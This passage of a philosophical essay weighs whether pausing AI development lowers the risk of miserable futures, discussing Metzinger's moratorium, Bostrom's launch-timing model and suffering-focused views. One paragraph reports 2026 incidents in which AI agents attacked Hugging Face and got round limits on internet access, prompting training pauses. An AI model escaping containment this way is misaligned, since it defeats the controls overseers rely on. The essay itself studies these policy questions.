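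Factory farming is a reason to doubt that slowing AI would make miserable futures less likely. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and by 2020 the number had risen to about 70 billion. Over those fifty years, the science of animal minds improved and the animal protection movement grew. There were also more people, and they could afford more meat, so the rise doesn't prove that people became more callous. But it suggests that another fifty years wouldn't automatically protect digital minds, whose owners would also profit from ignoring their suffering.

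jonleighton and david-veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, warn that aligning AI with our present values could preserve our moral blind spots or even lock them in. If they are right, a successful alignment project could itself lead to a great deal of misery. A delay would help with this only if people used it to change those values, and most proposals for a pause are about making AI controllable.

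### Metzinger's moratorium

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has made the best-known proposal for a delay aimed specifically at suffering. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He is worried about "negative phenomenology", which he defines as any conscious experience that a system would avoid if it had a choice. Biological evolution has already caused one explosion of such experience, in an enormous number of animals. He wants to prevent a second one in machines. His argument has three steps:

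1. One should never risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
2. Nobody can calculate the risk of an explosion of suffering in machines, because there is no good theory of consciousness or suffering, but the result could be dramatic and irrevocable.
3. Anyone who wants to prevent such an explosion should also want to reduce our ignorance about it.

He therefore pairs the ban with a research programme, and its findings could end the ban before 2050 or extend it.

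Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness. The Asymmetry is narrower because it is only about creating new beings. But artificial minds would be new beings, so a believer in the Asymmetry can accept most of his argument. If she agrees with Pummer that happiness can justify some suffering, she might permit machines whose lives would be good overall. She would still want to know in advance that their lives would be good, which nobody can know at present.

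The research programme shows how a delay could lower misery risk. Metzinger proposes four conditions that are each necessary for suffering. They include being conscious and having a conscious model of oneself, so that one experiences the suffering as one's own. If engineers could reliably block any one of the four in an AI system, it couldn't suffer. A company could then build capable AI workers without worrying about their welfare.

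That condition is far from certain to hold, and Metzinger acknowledges two ways in which his plan could go wrong. The research needed to understand artificial suffering might create the first case of it. The writer Magnus Vinding has also pointed out to him that a better understanding of suffering would help malicious people to produce it. Metzinger adds that artificial suffering may become commercially attractive if it gives systems a motivation they can't switch off and so makes them learn faster. A company with evidence that pain improves performance might build systems that feel pain, contrary to Metzinger's hopes.

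How much his ban would slow AI depends almost entirely on what "knowingly risks" means. Few AI companies are trying to create consciousness. Caviola and Saad's experts expected most digital minds to be unintended, so a ban on deliberate attempts alone would miss them. But if a developer who accepts the experts' 20% estimate for 2030 counts as knowingly taking a risk, the ban could cover much of the industry. If not, a company could build a superintelligence without breaking the ban. Even a strict version would not protect human victims of a permanent dictatorship.

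*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology (2024)* argues that Metzinger's call for a moratorium is unsound as he formulates it and depends on a category error common in discussions of AI. To defeat the proposal, this objection would have to establish that machines can't suffer. Showing that machine suffering is unproven isn't enough, because Metzinger's argument starts from that uncertainty.

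*On the ethics of constructing conscious AI (2023)* raises a different difficulty. It treats pain as a means of regulating behaviour and raises doubts about whether a system could have this function without subjective suffering. If those doubts are justified, the research might show that some useful kinds of mind have to suffer. Companies would then build those minds unless the temporary ban became permanent for them. A delay would still be worthwhile, since it is better to learn this before billions of such minds exist.

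Steve Grand, who has worked on artificial creatures with a simple form of imagination, takes almost the opposite position to Metzinger. He thinks building them helps people ask what consciousness is and which other beings have it. Tomasik replies that this sort of reasoning can justify any speed. People can argue for slowing a technology down to leave time for reflection, or for speeding it up so that others take its risks seriously while those risks are still manageable. He thinks philosophers already have plenty of technical work on artificial consciousness to discuss, and he would rather wait until society is more humane.

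### How a delay could make misery more likely

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm apart from postponing AI's benefits. He doesn't assess how they affect the risk of miserable lives in particular. The table gives that assessment, with some of the fourteen combined.

| How a pause could backfire | What this would do to misery risk |
|---|---|
| Development continues in secret, or moves to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states | Raises it if the new developers care less about suffering |
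| An exemption for national security moves work into the military | Raises the risk of a coup and a lasting dictatorship |
| The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value, or countries accuse each other of cheating on an agreement | Raises the risk of war and of AI systems built to make threats |
| Enforcement requires a powerful control apparatus | Raises the risk that a tyranny becomes permanent |
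| Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances abruptly when the pause ends | Leaves less time to notice problems, and lets more people run digital minds |
| Recession and pessimism make people see the world as a fight over limited resources | Raises it somewhat, through conflict and intolerance |
| The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and other dangers | Has little effect unless the damage leads to lasting misery |
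| The pause comes too early, or people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows | Makes a useful pause less likely later |
| Poor regulation produces paperwork instead of safety | Wastes the time gained |
| Some campaigners turn to violence, or AI companies close ranks against safety researchers | Makes careful rules harder to agree |
| A temporary pause turns into a permanent ban | Removes most of AI's routes to misery, along with AI's help against other misery |

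Several of these would matter to anyone, but an asymmetric view changes their relative importance. On the total view, a permanent ban could be a disaster because of the happy lives it prevented. On an asymmetric view, that loss doesn't count, but the ban would still deprive existing people of longer and better lives, and it would allow some miserable lives that good AI could have prevented. A pause that helped establish a worldwide tyranny would be much worse, because the tyranny could create the misery that the pause was supposed to avoid.

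Critics of pausing often worry that development will move elsewhere. Tomasik accepts that if the United States slowed its technology and China didn't, it could be slightly worse for China to control the future, because China has a more authoritarian government and, he thinks, less concern for animals. But he guesses that the speed of the whole world's technology matters far more. He also thinks that slower American progress in military technology would reduce the pressure on other countries to keep up. His argument was easier to accept when he last updated the essay in 2015 and AI was further off. If leading developers are only months apart, as Bostrom believes, one that pauses may quickly lose its chance to influence how others build AI. Tomasik does say that a slowdown only among the cautious would probably be worse than none.

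Moving AI development into the military looks more dangerous. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) describes the militarisation of AI as "the real risk" and argues that Anthropic's warnings strengthen the American tendency to treat AI as a weapon against China. It compares this with the US government's decision in the 1970s to classify encryption as a weapon, and argues that national security claims tend to favour state power over individual rights. Militarisation matters for misery risk because heads of state and military officials are among the people most likely to use AI to seize power. If a moratorium stopped companies but let the armed forces continue in secret, the armed forces would have more of the technology and fewer outsiders could see what they were doing.

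The effect of enforcement is harder to judge. A government that wanted to stop advanced AI would have to monitor large data centres and the supply of specialised chips. That isn't obviously more oppressive than controlling nuclear material, which countries have done for decades without creating a world dictatorship. But chips and algorithms may improve until people can run dangerous systems on ordinary computers. Governments would then have to monitor almost everyone to enforce a ban, which would make a long ban far more dangerous than a short one. If they stopped enforcing the ban instead, any cruel person with a computer might be able to create minds that suffer.

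Tomasik notes that more computing power at the end of a pause would also let more groups enter the race. This could make threats between rival AI systems more likely. A pause that slowed progress on chips and algorithms, as well as the training of new systems, would avoid much of this problem but would be harder to enforce.

#### When better alignment could mean more misery

Bostrom's list leaves out the danger that partial progress on alignment could turn extinction into a near miss. Tomasik discusses a "Laffer-type curve for alignment research" on his website, Reducing Suffering. On the economist Arthur Laffer's curve, government revenue first rises and then falls as tax rates go up. The risk of misery could likewise rise with the first improvements in alignment and fall only with later ones.

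Some made-up numbers show how this could affect the length of a delay.

| Delay | Everyone dies | Near miss with mass misery | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Two years | 40% | 4% | 56% |
| Twenty years | 5% | 0.5% | 94.5% |

In this example, a two-year delay halves the risk of extinction but quadruples the risk of mass misery. A twenty-year delay reduces both. Someone who cared only about existing people's survival might be content with two years, while someone who accepted the Asymmetry would want to wait much longer or not at all.

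The strength of this worry depends on how good alignment already is. It is greater for people who think AI built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, because more alignment research might often replace extinction with something worse. If the chance of extinction is closer to 10%, there are fewer cases where that could happen, and more research probably prevents more near misses than it creates.

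Delay could also increase misery in a simpler way, by making humanity more likely to survive. Survival makes a huge future population more likely, and some of its members would probably be miserable. Someone who thinks happy lives can offset miserable ones needn't worry much about this as long as the misery is rare. Anyone who rejects offsetting should want a delay to do more than prevent extinction.

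### Three ways to pause

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause by who carries them out. In the mildest, the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to produce a tyranny or a permanent ban. Bostrom says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, so the pause would probably be short. A few months could be enough to find a serious fault in a system, and possibly to catch a near miss, but not to develop a science of artificial suffering. This kind of pause also does nothing to limit the power of the developer, which would have the most capable system during the pause. Since leaders of AI projects are among those who might attempt a coup, outsiders should be able to see what the company does with that system.

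The laboratories' pauses of 2026 were mostly of this kind. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Axios reported in August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. Six days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in some of the company's riskier training. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after an agent got round limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. This time OpenAI set no date for resuming. It would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

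Häggström had earlier criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for wanting to press ahead with more capable AI. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

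These events show that companies will stop work when their systems do something alarming, which many people had doubted. But they stopped because agents had broken out of their restrictions or might do so. Better containment makes miserable futures less likely to the extent that misaligned AI would cause them. Containment doesn't reveal whether the agents can suffer, and it could help a dictator by giving him AI systems that reliably obey. Outside evaluators might reduce the risk more if companies let them examine who can give the systems orders and how the systems' welfare is affected.

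A government moratorium could last longer, giving legislators time to write laws on military AI and the treatment of digital minds, and researchers time to study consciousness. It also brings more of the dangers in the table, including militarisation and the risk that a government uses AI to stay in power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium that results from technical advice is less likely to become permanent than one that results from a mass movement against AI. He also considers letting developers proceed once they meet safety standards, which might be better in theory, but he doubts that regulators could define the standards precisely enough. A standard for suffering would be even harder to write, since nobody has a reliable test for it. For misery risk, the most important detail of a national moratorium is probably whether it covers the armed forces, and one that doesn't might well be worse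 than no moratorium.

An international prohibition could solve that problem if it bound every country's military and inspectors could verify compliance. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one that would halt dangerous advances in AI but let people keep using current, safe applications. It would last until AI development could continue without the risks they describe, which include extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. Someone worried about misery would also want it to last until development could continue without the risks of artificial suffering and permanent tyranny. Otherwise the ban might end as soon as people could control advanced AI, whatever they intended to do with it.

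A worldwide ban gives the most time of the three kinds, but it also carries the greatest risk of an enforcement system that nobody can escape. Bostrom fears that it could eventually lead to global totalitarianism, and that without tight enforcement AI development would continue only in the least cooperative countries. He suggests a more limited pause, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. This seems less likely to create a tyranny because it needs only a few inspectors at a few sites, but it would also give much less time for anything except urgent safety work.

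Häggström also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The people and digital minds who might be miserable because of it couldn't vote. But many voters presumably care about their descendants, who could be among the victims, so a vote might protect future people better than a decision by a few companies would.

### Miserable lives that begin during a delay

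Even under the Asymmetry, waiting has a downside. Some of the people born next year will have miserable lives, and advanced AI might have prevented this by curing a disease or ending extreme poverty. Bostrom emphasises that the world without superintelligence isn't safe, citing the 170,000 people who die every day and widespread suffering among humans and animals. In his view, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want AI sooner than those who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and may not be able to wait.

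About 130 million babies are born each year, according to United Nations estimates. If one in a hundred has a life that is not worth living, 1.3 million miserable lives begin every year, and 13 million would begin during a ten-year delay. The true proportion is very hard to establish, and surveys of life satisfaction don't settle it, because a person can be dissatisfied with a life that is well worth living. The delay would also not be responsible for all of these lives. Even without it, AI would have to arrive on time, work as hoped and reach the people who need it to prevent their misery, and some causes of misery, such as cruelty within families, might not have a technical cure.

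The harm from delay is much larger if we count animals. The Asymmetry is usually stated for people, but its reasoning seems to apply to any creature whose life can be worse than nothing. If advanced AI ended factory farming as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would mean about 700 billion more land animals killed for meat at the 2020 rate, many of them after miserable lives. That is seven times the 100 billion miserable people there would be in Thornley's Good Future if one life in a million were miserable. But most farmed land animals are chickens, and farmers typically kill the ones they raise for meat at around six weeks. At six weeks each, 700 billion animals would live about 80 billion years in total, while 100 billion people living 70 years each would live seven trillion.

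So a believer in the Asymmetry has to count the harm done by waiting, even if she cares only about misery. If good AI is very likely and would soon relieve most of the world's suffering, a delay that barely changes the risk of miserable lives does more harm than good. But *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* points out that AI could either substantially reduce suffering or amplify harmful institutions. A meat company could use it to invent an appealing substitute for chicken, or to fit more chickens into a shed. If rushing AI development locked in the second use, factory farming could continue for millions of years instead of ten years.

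### What suffering-focused researchers think about pausing

Many people whose main aim is to reduce suffering are much less enthusiastic about a pause in AI development than people whose main worry is extinction.

Tomasik is the most sympathetic to slowing down in general. He thinks that, as a rule of thumb, advancing technology may do more harm than good, and he lists computer hardware and artificial consciousness among the technologies it is probably bad to accelerate. But he is close to undecided about whether humans should stay in control of AI, giving only a 52% probability that AGI under human control would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI. That figure measures his confidence about which would be worse, so one could still be far worse than the other.

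In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) uses this estimate to challenge the usual case for pausing. Vinding, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with fellow s-risk researcher Tobias Baumann, complains that people often discuss AI as if the only possibilities were a bad future where humanity loses control and goes extinct and a good one where it keeps control. He thinks humans have treated one another and other animals so badly that a future under their control could also be horrific. If so, a pause that helped humans keep control could reduce one kind of misery and increase another.

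Vinding agrees with supporters of a pause that preventing horrific AI-controlled outcomes is urgent, and he doesn't oppose campaigning for one. But he is highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do more good than harm, and he doubts that pushing for one is among the best ways to reduce future suffering. He would rather persuade more people to take s-risks seriously and support what he, Baumann and others call worst-case AI safety, which focuses on preventing the worst failures instead of making AI do everything its makers want.

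Tomasik asked in 2013 whether it would be better if the whole world developed technology more slowly, while Vinding's 2024 essay was about whether activists should spend their limited time on a pause that governments might carry out badly. Someone can answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the difference between the essays doesn't show that suffering-focused researchers have turned against slowing AI. More recent proposals haven't settled whether to slow it. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* takes no position on a pause. It recommends research into whether existing policies would reduce suffering, and suggests measures such as better monitoring, restrictions on how people use AI and international cooperation.

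Vinding's argument about priorities is persuasive for a small organisation that has to choose one campaign, but it is weaker as advice to a government, which can both slow AI and pay for research on suffering. A pause also provides the time that worst-case safety work needs. Without that work, a government could delay AI for ten years and still not know whether the systems it then allowed could suffer.

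## A worked calculation of when to slow down

Someone who accepts the Asymmetry has to weigh the misery of future people against the years that existing people would lose by waiting. Bostrom has a detailed model of those lost years. It leaves out future people's misery, which isn't hard to add.

### Bostrom's model for existing people

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at roughly 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Suppose we must launch a superintelligence now or never, and launching would kill everyone with probability x. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below about 97%. Bostrom compares launching to risky heart surgery for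 a patient who would soon die without it.

The tolerable risk depends on how much longer superintelligence would let people live. If it gave them only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the tolerable risk would drop to 33%.

Most people would think it insane to accept a 97% risk of death in this gamble. Häggström suspects that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in order to live to 1,000. Another critic noticed a footnote where Bostrom allows the risk of death to mean the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the model would also justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only the effect on life expectancy, and that it ignores fairness and the possibility that each extra year is worth less than the last. This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic,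 but it also means that nobody should quote the 97% as a policy.

He then asks when to launch, given that safety research makes a later launch less dangerous. If the launch happens after t years, someone alive today can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The chance that a launch today would kill everyone is p₀, and safety research reduces it at the rate r. The first term is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The second is the 1,400 years after launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving until then and the chance that the launch goes well. The launch date that makes E(t) largest is

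t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is now.

This amounts to launching as soon as the death risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If r is 0.02, so that the risk falls by about 2% a year, you launch when the risk is 54%. If r is 0.05, you wait until it is 32%. These thresholds are so high because, in the model, one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting and loses the chance of a very long life.

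The best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Suppose the risk starts at 80%. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, waiting achieves too little and the best delay is zero. If it falls by 2% a year, the best delay is about 20 years. If it falls by 63% a year, the best delay is three and a half years.

The best launch date hardly depends on the figure of 1,400 years, so it is a mistake to object that this figure is arbitrary and that a million years would make the model recommend launching at once in nearly every case. With a million years and r at 0.05, you would launch at a risk of 33% instead of 32%. Rerunning the model also doesn't postpone the launch forever. If it recommends waiting three years now, it will recommend waiting two years a year from now, because the death risk will have fallen in the meantime. Bostrom does mention that the launch could be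 postponed endlessly for another reason, since the people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

He adds several refinements. If people care 3% less about each year of their lives than about the year before, they should generally wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. If life after launch would be much better than life now, they should launch sooner. Risk aversion lowers the risk they should accept. In his middle case, he makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, which by itself would lower the tolerable risk of an immediate launch from 97% to about 93%.

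None of these refinements allows a life to be worse than nothing. Bostrom uses only positive quality weights, defines catastrophe as death, and sets digital minds aside. His main formula for risk aversion isn't defined for a negative total. Some readers defended the omission by saying that vast suffering is one of the "arcane" matters he leaves for later. Others answered that fates worse than death occur every day and so aren't arcane. That answer seems right, at least for people who already exist.

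Häggström mainly objects that the model ignores people's actual preferences, including their concern for future generations. Bostrom does consider concern for other people, but only for those already alive. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, because old people want their grandchildren to have a safer launch and young people want their grandparents to live to see one. When critics pressed him, he said he wouldn't endorse concern for existing people alone as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. A believer in the Asymmetry can accept this and add a concern about the misery of future people.

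The calculation below uses Bostrom's formulas, but its figures for misery are invented to illustrate what the answer depends on.

### Misery among people alive today

Return to the choice between launching now and never launching. Suppose there is a 10% chance that existing people would survive the launch and live 1,400 miserable years, each as bad as a good year is good. Launching then makes sense only if

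(1 − x − 0.1) × 1,400 − 0.1 × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 77%. The tolerable risk of death has fallen by twenty percentage points. Ten of these would be lost even if the bad outcome were painless, because there is a smaller chance of a good one. The other ten come from the misery itself.

Many people think a year of agony is much worse than an ordinary good year is good. The table shows the highest tolerable death risk if a year of misery is as bad as one, five or ten good years are good.

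| Chance of 1,400 miserable years | One good year | Five good years | Ten good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| 10% | 77% | 37% | Never launch |
| 25% | 47% | Never launch | Never launch |

"Never launch" means that existing people would do better without superintelligence even if it had no chance of killing them. So Bostrom's optimistic result depends on his assumption that the worst AI can do is kill us. Even a presentist has to accept this, because the table counts only people who are already alive. But a 10% chance that AI makes existing people miserable would be very high. Someone would have to keep billions of people alive against their will, and most of the ways AI could go wrong wouldn't give anyone a reason to do that. At 1%, misery among existing people makes little difference to Bostrom's result unless it is extremely intense.

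### Misery among future people

For future people, the useful comparison is between launching now and launching a year later. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and r is 0.02. Under Bostrom's model, it is then best to launch immediately, because the risk is already well below 54%.

Existing people initially lose about 21.4 life-years each per year of waiting. During the year, 2.5% of them die, and each of those people loses an 80% chance of 1,400 years, for an average loss of 28 years across everyone. Safety research lowers the risk of death from AI by about 0.4 percentage points, which adds back 5.6 years, and living through the year itself adds one more. The net loss is 28 − 5.6 − 1 = 21.4 years. This rate falls slightly during the year, so the total for the first year is 21.3 life-years per person, or 1.7 × 10¹¹ life-years for eight billion people.

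Now suppose the future might contain N miserable people who each live for 50 years, and that a year of suffering counts as much as a lost year of good life. A year's delay breaks even if

50 × N × (the fall in misery risk) = 1.7 × 10¹¹.

| Miserable lives in the bad future | Fall in misery risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 34 percentage points |
| 10¹¹ | 3.4 points |
| 10¹³ | 0.034 points |
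| 10¹⁵ | 0.00034 points |

If the misery risk starts at 5% and a hundred billion (10¹¹) lives would be miserable, a one-year delay would have to remove more than two-thirds of the risk to be worthwhile. With ten trillion (10¹³) miserable lives, a reduction of 0.034 percentage points would be enough, or about 1/150 of the risk.

Nobody knows how fast misery risk would fall, but suppose it starts at 5% and falls by 2% of its value each year, like the death risk in this example. The first year of delay then lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. That reduction justifies the delay if the bad future would contain more than about 3.4 trillion miserable lives. A permanent dictatorship over ten billion people per century would take about 34,000 years to produce that many, even if all its subjects were miserable. A civilisation with many digital minds could reach that number quickly.

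Under the same assumptions, with 10¹³ miserable lives at stake, each year of delay removes less misery than the year before. If each year's government counts the roughly eight billion people alive at that time, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 40 years. If the government keeps counting only the people alive today, waiting remains worthwhile indefinitely, because those people die faster than the misery risk falls. Leaving out people born during the delay looks like a mistake, since they also want to live a long time.

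Someone with a vaguer concern for future people might be willing to give up a tenth of her life expectancy for them. In this example, that would allow a delay of about five years.

#### Two assumptions that make delay look worse than it is

Bostrom's constant death rate overstates the life-years lost to a short delay. If one person in 40 died each year, there would be about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he quotes. People can have 40 years left on average while far fewer than one in 40 die this year, because most deaths come in old age. With 170,000 deaths a day, existing people would lose only about 2.2 life-years each from the first year of delay, roughly a tenth of the model's figure. The break-even point for 10¹¹ miserable lives then falls from 3.4 points to 0.35. The correction is smaller for long delays, because the people alive today would get older and die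 at a higher rate.

Assuming a 50-year lifespan may also understate the misery. If medicine could give existing people another 1,400 years, miserable future people might live that long too. With 1,400 years of suffering per life and Bostrom's death rate, the break-even point for 10¹¹ lives is 0.12 points.

These corrections matter most for a pause of a year or two. If both are right, a short pause might be worthwhile even if it lowered misery risk by only a few hundredths of a point.

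### If delay makes misery more likely

The calculation leaves open whether delay lowers or raises misery risk. Delay could raise it, for example, by moving AI development into the military. With 10¹³ miserable lives at stake, a rise of 0.034 points per year of delay would double the harm of waiting, and a rise of 0.34 points would make it eleven times as great.

Near misses could have an even larger effect. In the earlier made-up example, a two-year delay cut the risk that everyone dies from 80% to 40% but raised the risk of a near miss with mass misery from 1% to 4%. The lower death risk adds at most 560 expected years of life per existing person, or about 4.5 × 10¹² in total. If the near miss would involve 10¹³ miserable people living 50 years each, the three-percentage-point increase in its risk adds 1.5 × 10¹³ expected years of suffering. The delay would then do more than three times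 as much harm as good.

Someone who accepts the Asymmetry therefore has to judge whether delay reduces or increases misery risk before she can favour slowing AI. The larger she thinks the miserable future would be, the more strongly she should support slowing AI in the first case and oppose it in the second.

If she is unsure whether a delay lowers or raises the risk of misery, she can average the possibilities. Suppose she thinks a year's delay is equally likely to lower the risk by one point or raise it by one point. The delay then doesn't change her overall probability of a miserable future, so her decision depends only on the loss to existing people. If she instead thinks the delay has a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it, the expected fall is 0.1 points, which is enough to justify the delay if 10¹³ lives are at stake.

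### When the future might also be happy

The calculation so far has not included happy future people. Suppose there is also a 60% chance of a future with 10¹³ happy lives, each lasting 50 years and as good as the miserable lives are bad. Assume that the risk of the miserable future is still 5%, that a year's delay still lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, and that delay doesn't affect the 60% chance.

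Launching now then brings 3 × 10¹⁴ expected years of happiness and 2.5 × 10¹³ expected years of suffering. If happiness can offset suffering anywhere in the same gamble, the misery term is zero whether we launch now or wait. Only the loss to existing people remains, so we should launch now. If happiness can offset suffering only in the same outcome, the misery term is not zero, because the miserable future contains no happy people. A year's delay then prevents 5 × 10¹¹ expected years of suffering, about three times the loss to existing people.

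Someone who accepts offsetting across the whole gamble might still have to count the misery. Thomas's rule depends on how much more happiness one option has than the other. Here delay leaves the chance of a happy future unchanged, so neither option has extra happiness, and nothing offsets the extra misery of launching now. If delay reduced the 60% chance of a happy future by 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because a nuclear war might come first, the lost happiness would be as large as the misery avoided, and the rule would permit either choice. But in this example delay also lowers the risk that everyone dies, so it is more likely to raise the chance of a happy future than to lower it, in which case misery remains a reason to wait.

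The misery term therefore disappears only for someone who accepts both that happiness can offset misery across the whole gamble and that a path's own happiness can excuse misery a slower path would have avoided.

### When existing people already want to wait

Future misery may not be needed to justify a delay. Suppose a launch today would have an 80% chance of killing everyone, and r is 0.05. Bostrom's formula gives

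t* = 20 × ln(0.8 × 0.075/0.0243) ≈ 18 years.

Existing people can expect 280 more years of life if the launch happens now and 617 if it happens in 18 years. By then the death risk has fallen to 32%, though in the model more than a third of the people alive today have died before the launch. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best delay is about 25 years.

In this example, someone who accepts the Asymmetry and someone who cares only about existing people can support the same policy for the first 18 years. They might disagree about what to do after that, but by then existing people lose relatively little from further delay. Waiting seven more years would take about 21 life-years from each of them, about as much as a single year's delay in the 20% example. With 10¹¹ miserable lives at stake, a fall in misery risk of about 3.3 percentage points over the seven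 years would be enough to offset that loss.

Misery could also be a reason to launch sooner than existing people would like, if delay makes it more likely. The first year of delay gains existing people about 50 life-years each at the starting rate, or 4 × 10¹¹ in total. If 10¹³ miserable lives are at stake, a rise in the risk of misery of 0.08 percentage points a year would cancel that gain.

The dispute about how dangerous AI is therefore affects how much the case for delay depends on the Asymmetry. If the risk of death is 80% and safety progress is reasonably fast, concern for existing people is enough to support a long delay. At 20% with slow progress, Bostrom's model supports no delay, so any case for waiting must rest on the misery of future people or on something else the model leaves out. One such factor is medical progress that doesn't need superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that effective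 treatments for ageing would make longer delays worthwhile, because people could wait without dying.

### Should tiny probabilities of vast misery decide?

The break-even reduction in misery risk can be tiny. Thornley's Good Future contains 10¹⁷ people. If a future that size were miserable instead, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of misery by 3.4 in 100 million. *The asymmetry and the far future* argues more generally that people who accept the Asymmetry and are neutral about adding happy lives are under pressure to treat steering the long-run future as overwhelmingly important. Given some further premises, their views have much the same practical implications as negative utilitarianism, the view that our only aim should be to minimise suffering.

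Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets any chance, however small, of a large enough prize or disaster outweigh a certain good. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Someone worried about future misery is also vulnerable to a version in which the stranger threatens to create 10³⁰ people in agony.

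One response is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon suggested treating anything below one in ten thousand as zero, because a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next 24 hours. That would let us ignore the mugger, but probably not misery risk. If the chance of a miserable future is 5%, it isn't small, even if one year's delay would change it only slightly. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's working paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she argues that longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most, can also survive if we discount small probabilities.

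The more moderate figures in the table don't raise this problem anyway. A change of 0.034 percentage points is about one in 2,900, roughly half the yearly risk of death for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Nobody thinks young people should ignore that risk when deciding whether to wear a seat belt.

Pummer's view allows someone to save 100 existing people rather than take what he calls the Future People Lottery, a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ happy people, because he doesn't measure permitting reasons by expected numbers. Refusing a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing 10²⁰ miserable lives is harder for him to justify, because on his view suffering gives requiring reasons that grow with its amount. He could deny that these reasons grow in proportion to expected numbers, but he would need an argument that doesn't depend on the difference between happiness and suffering.

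Partial aggregation offers another way to resist large numbers. On this view, many serious harms can outweigh one that is somewhat worse, but no number of headaches can outweigh a death. This doesn't help much here, because a life of misery is a serious harm. It might help if we discount each person's claim by how unlikely that person is to suffer, since every possible future person then has only a minute claim against us. But that version also makes it hard to give weight to any small risk spread over a large population. Tomi Francis argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that averting a slight chance of serious harm to very many people should sometimes take priority, contrary to the most popular ways of extending partial aggregation to risk.

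Risk aversion strengthens the worry about misery. Bostrom uses it to give people extra protection against losing the life they already have. If we applied it to humanity's future as a whole, it would give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and a future with trillions of miserable people is worse than one with nobody in it. Counting that misery double would halve every break-even figure in the table. His discount of 3% a year would have the opposite effect, because misery 200 years from now would count for about a four-hundredth as much as misery today. But he applies that discount to people's preferences about their own lives. Someone may care less about her own distant future, but that doesn't entitle her to care less about another person's agony because it happens later.

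The best reason not to base the decision on vast numbers of future lives is that our estimates aren't good enough. At 10¹⁷ lives, a year's delay is worthwhile on this calculation if it lowers misery risk by 3.4 in 100 million. In the 80% example, where existing people gain from waiting, a rise in misery risk of 8 in 100 million would cancel that gain. No evidence about military secrecy, alignment research or the treatment of digital minds could establish differences that small, and a slight change in our mood could reverse the answer. At 10¹³ lives, we would still need to know the effect of delay on misery risk to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Nobody has that much precision now, but a specific policy, such as a one-year pause that also applies to the armed forces, might have effects large enough for us to be fairly confident of their direction.

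## Whether the same reasoning favours extinction

In the calculation above, the only harm from an AI that kills everyone is that existing people lose their remaining years. Misery among future people can be thousands of times worse. One way to avoid that misery is to have no future people. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow might achieve that, and a slowdown that saved humanity would prevent it. If the Asymmetry therefore favours extinction, most people will take this as proof that the Asymmetry is false.

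The objection needs five premises:

1. Misery counts against a future, and happiness never counts in its favour or makes up for the misery.
2. Any realistic future in which humanity survives will contain miserable lives.
3. If humanity died out, there would be no more miserable lives.
4. This misery would be a greater evil than the harm that extinction does to people alive today.
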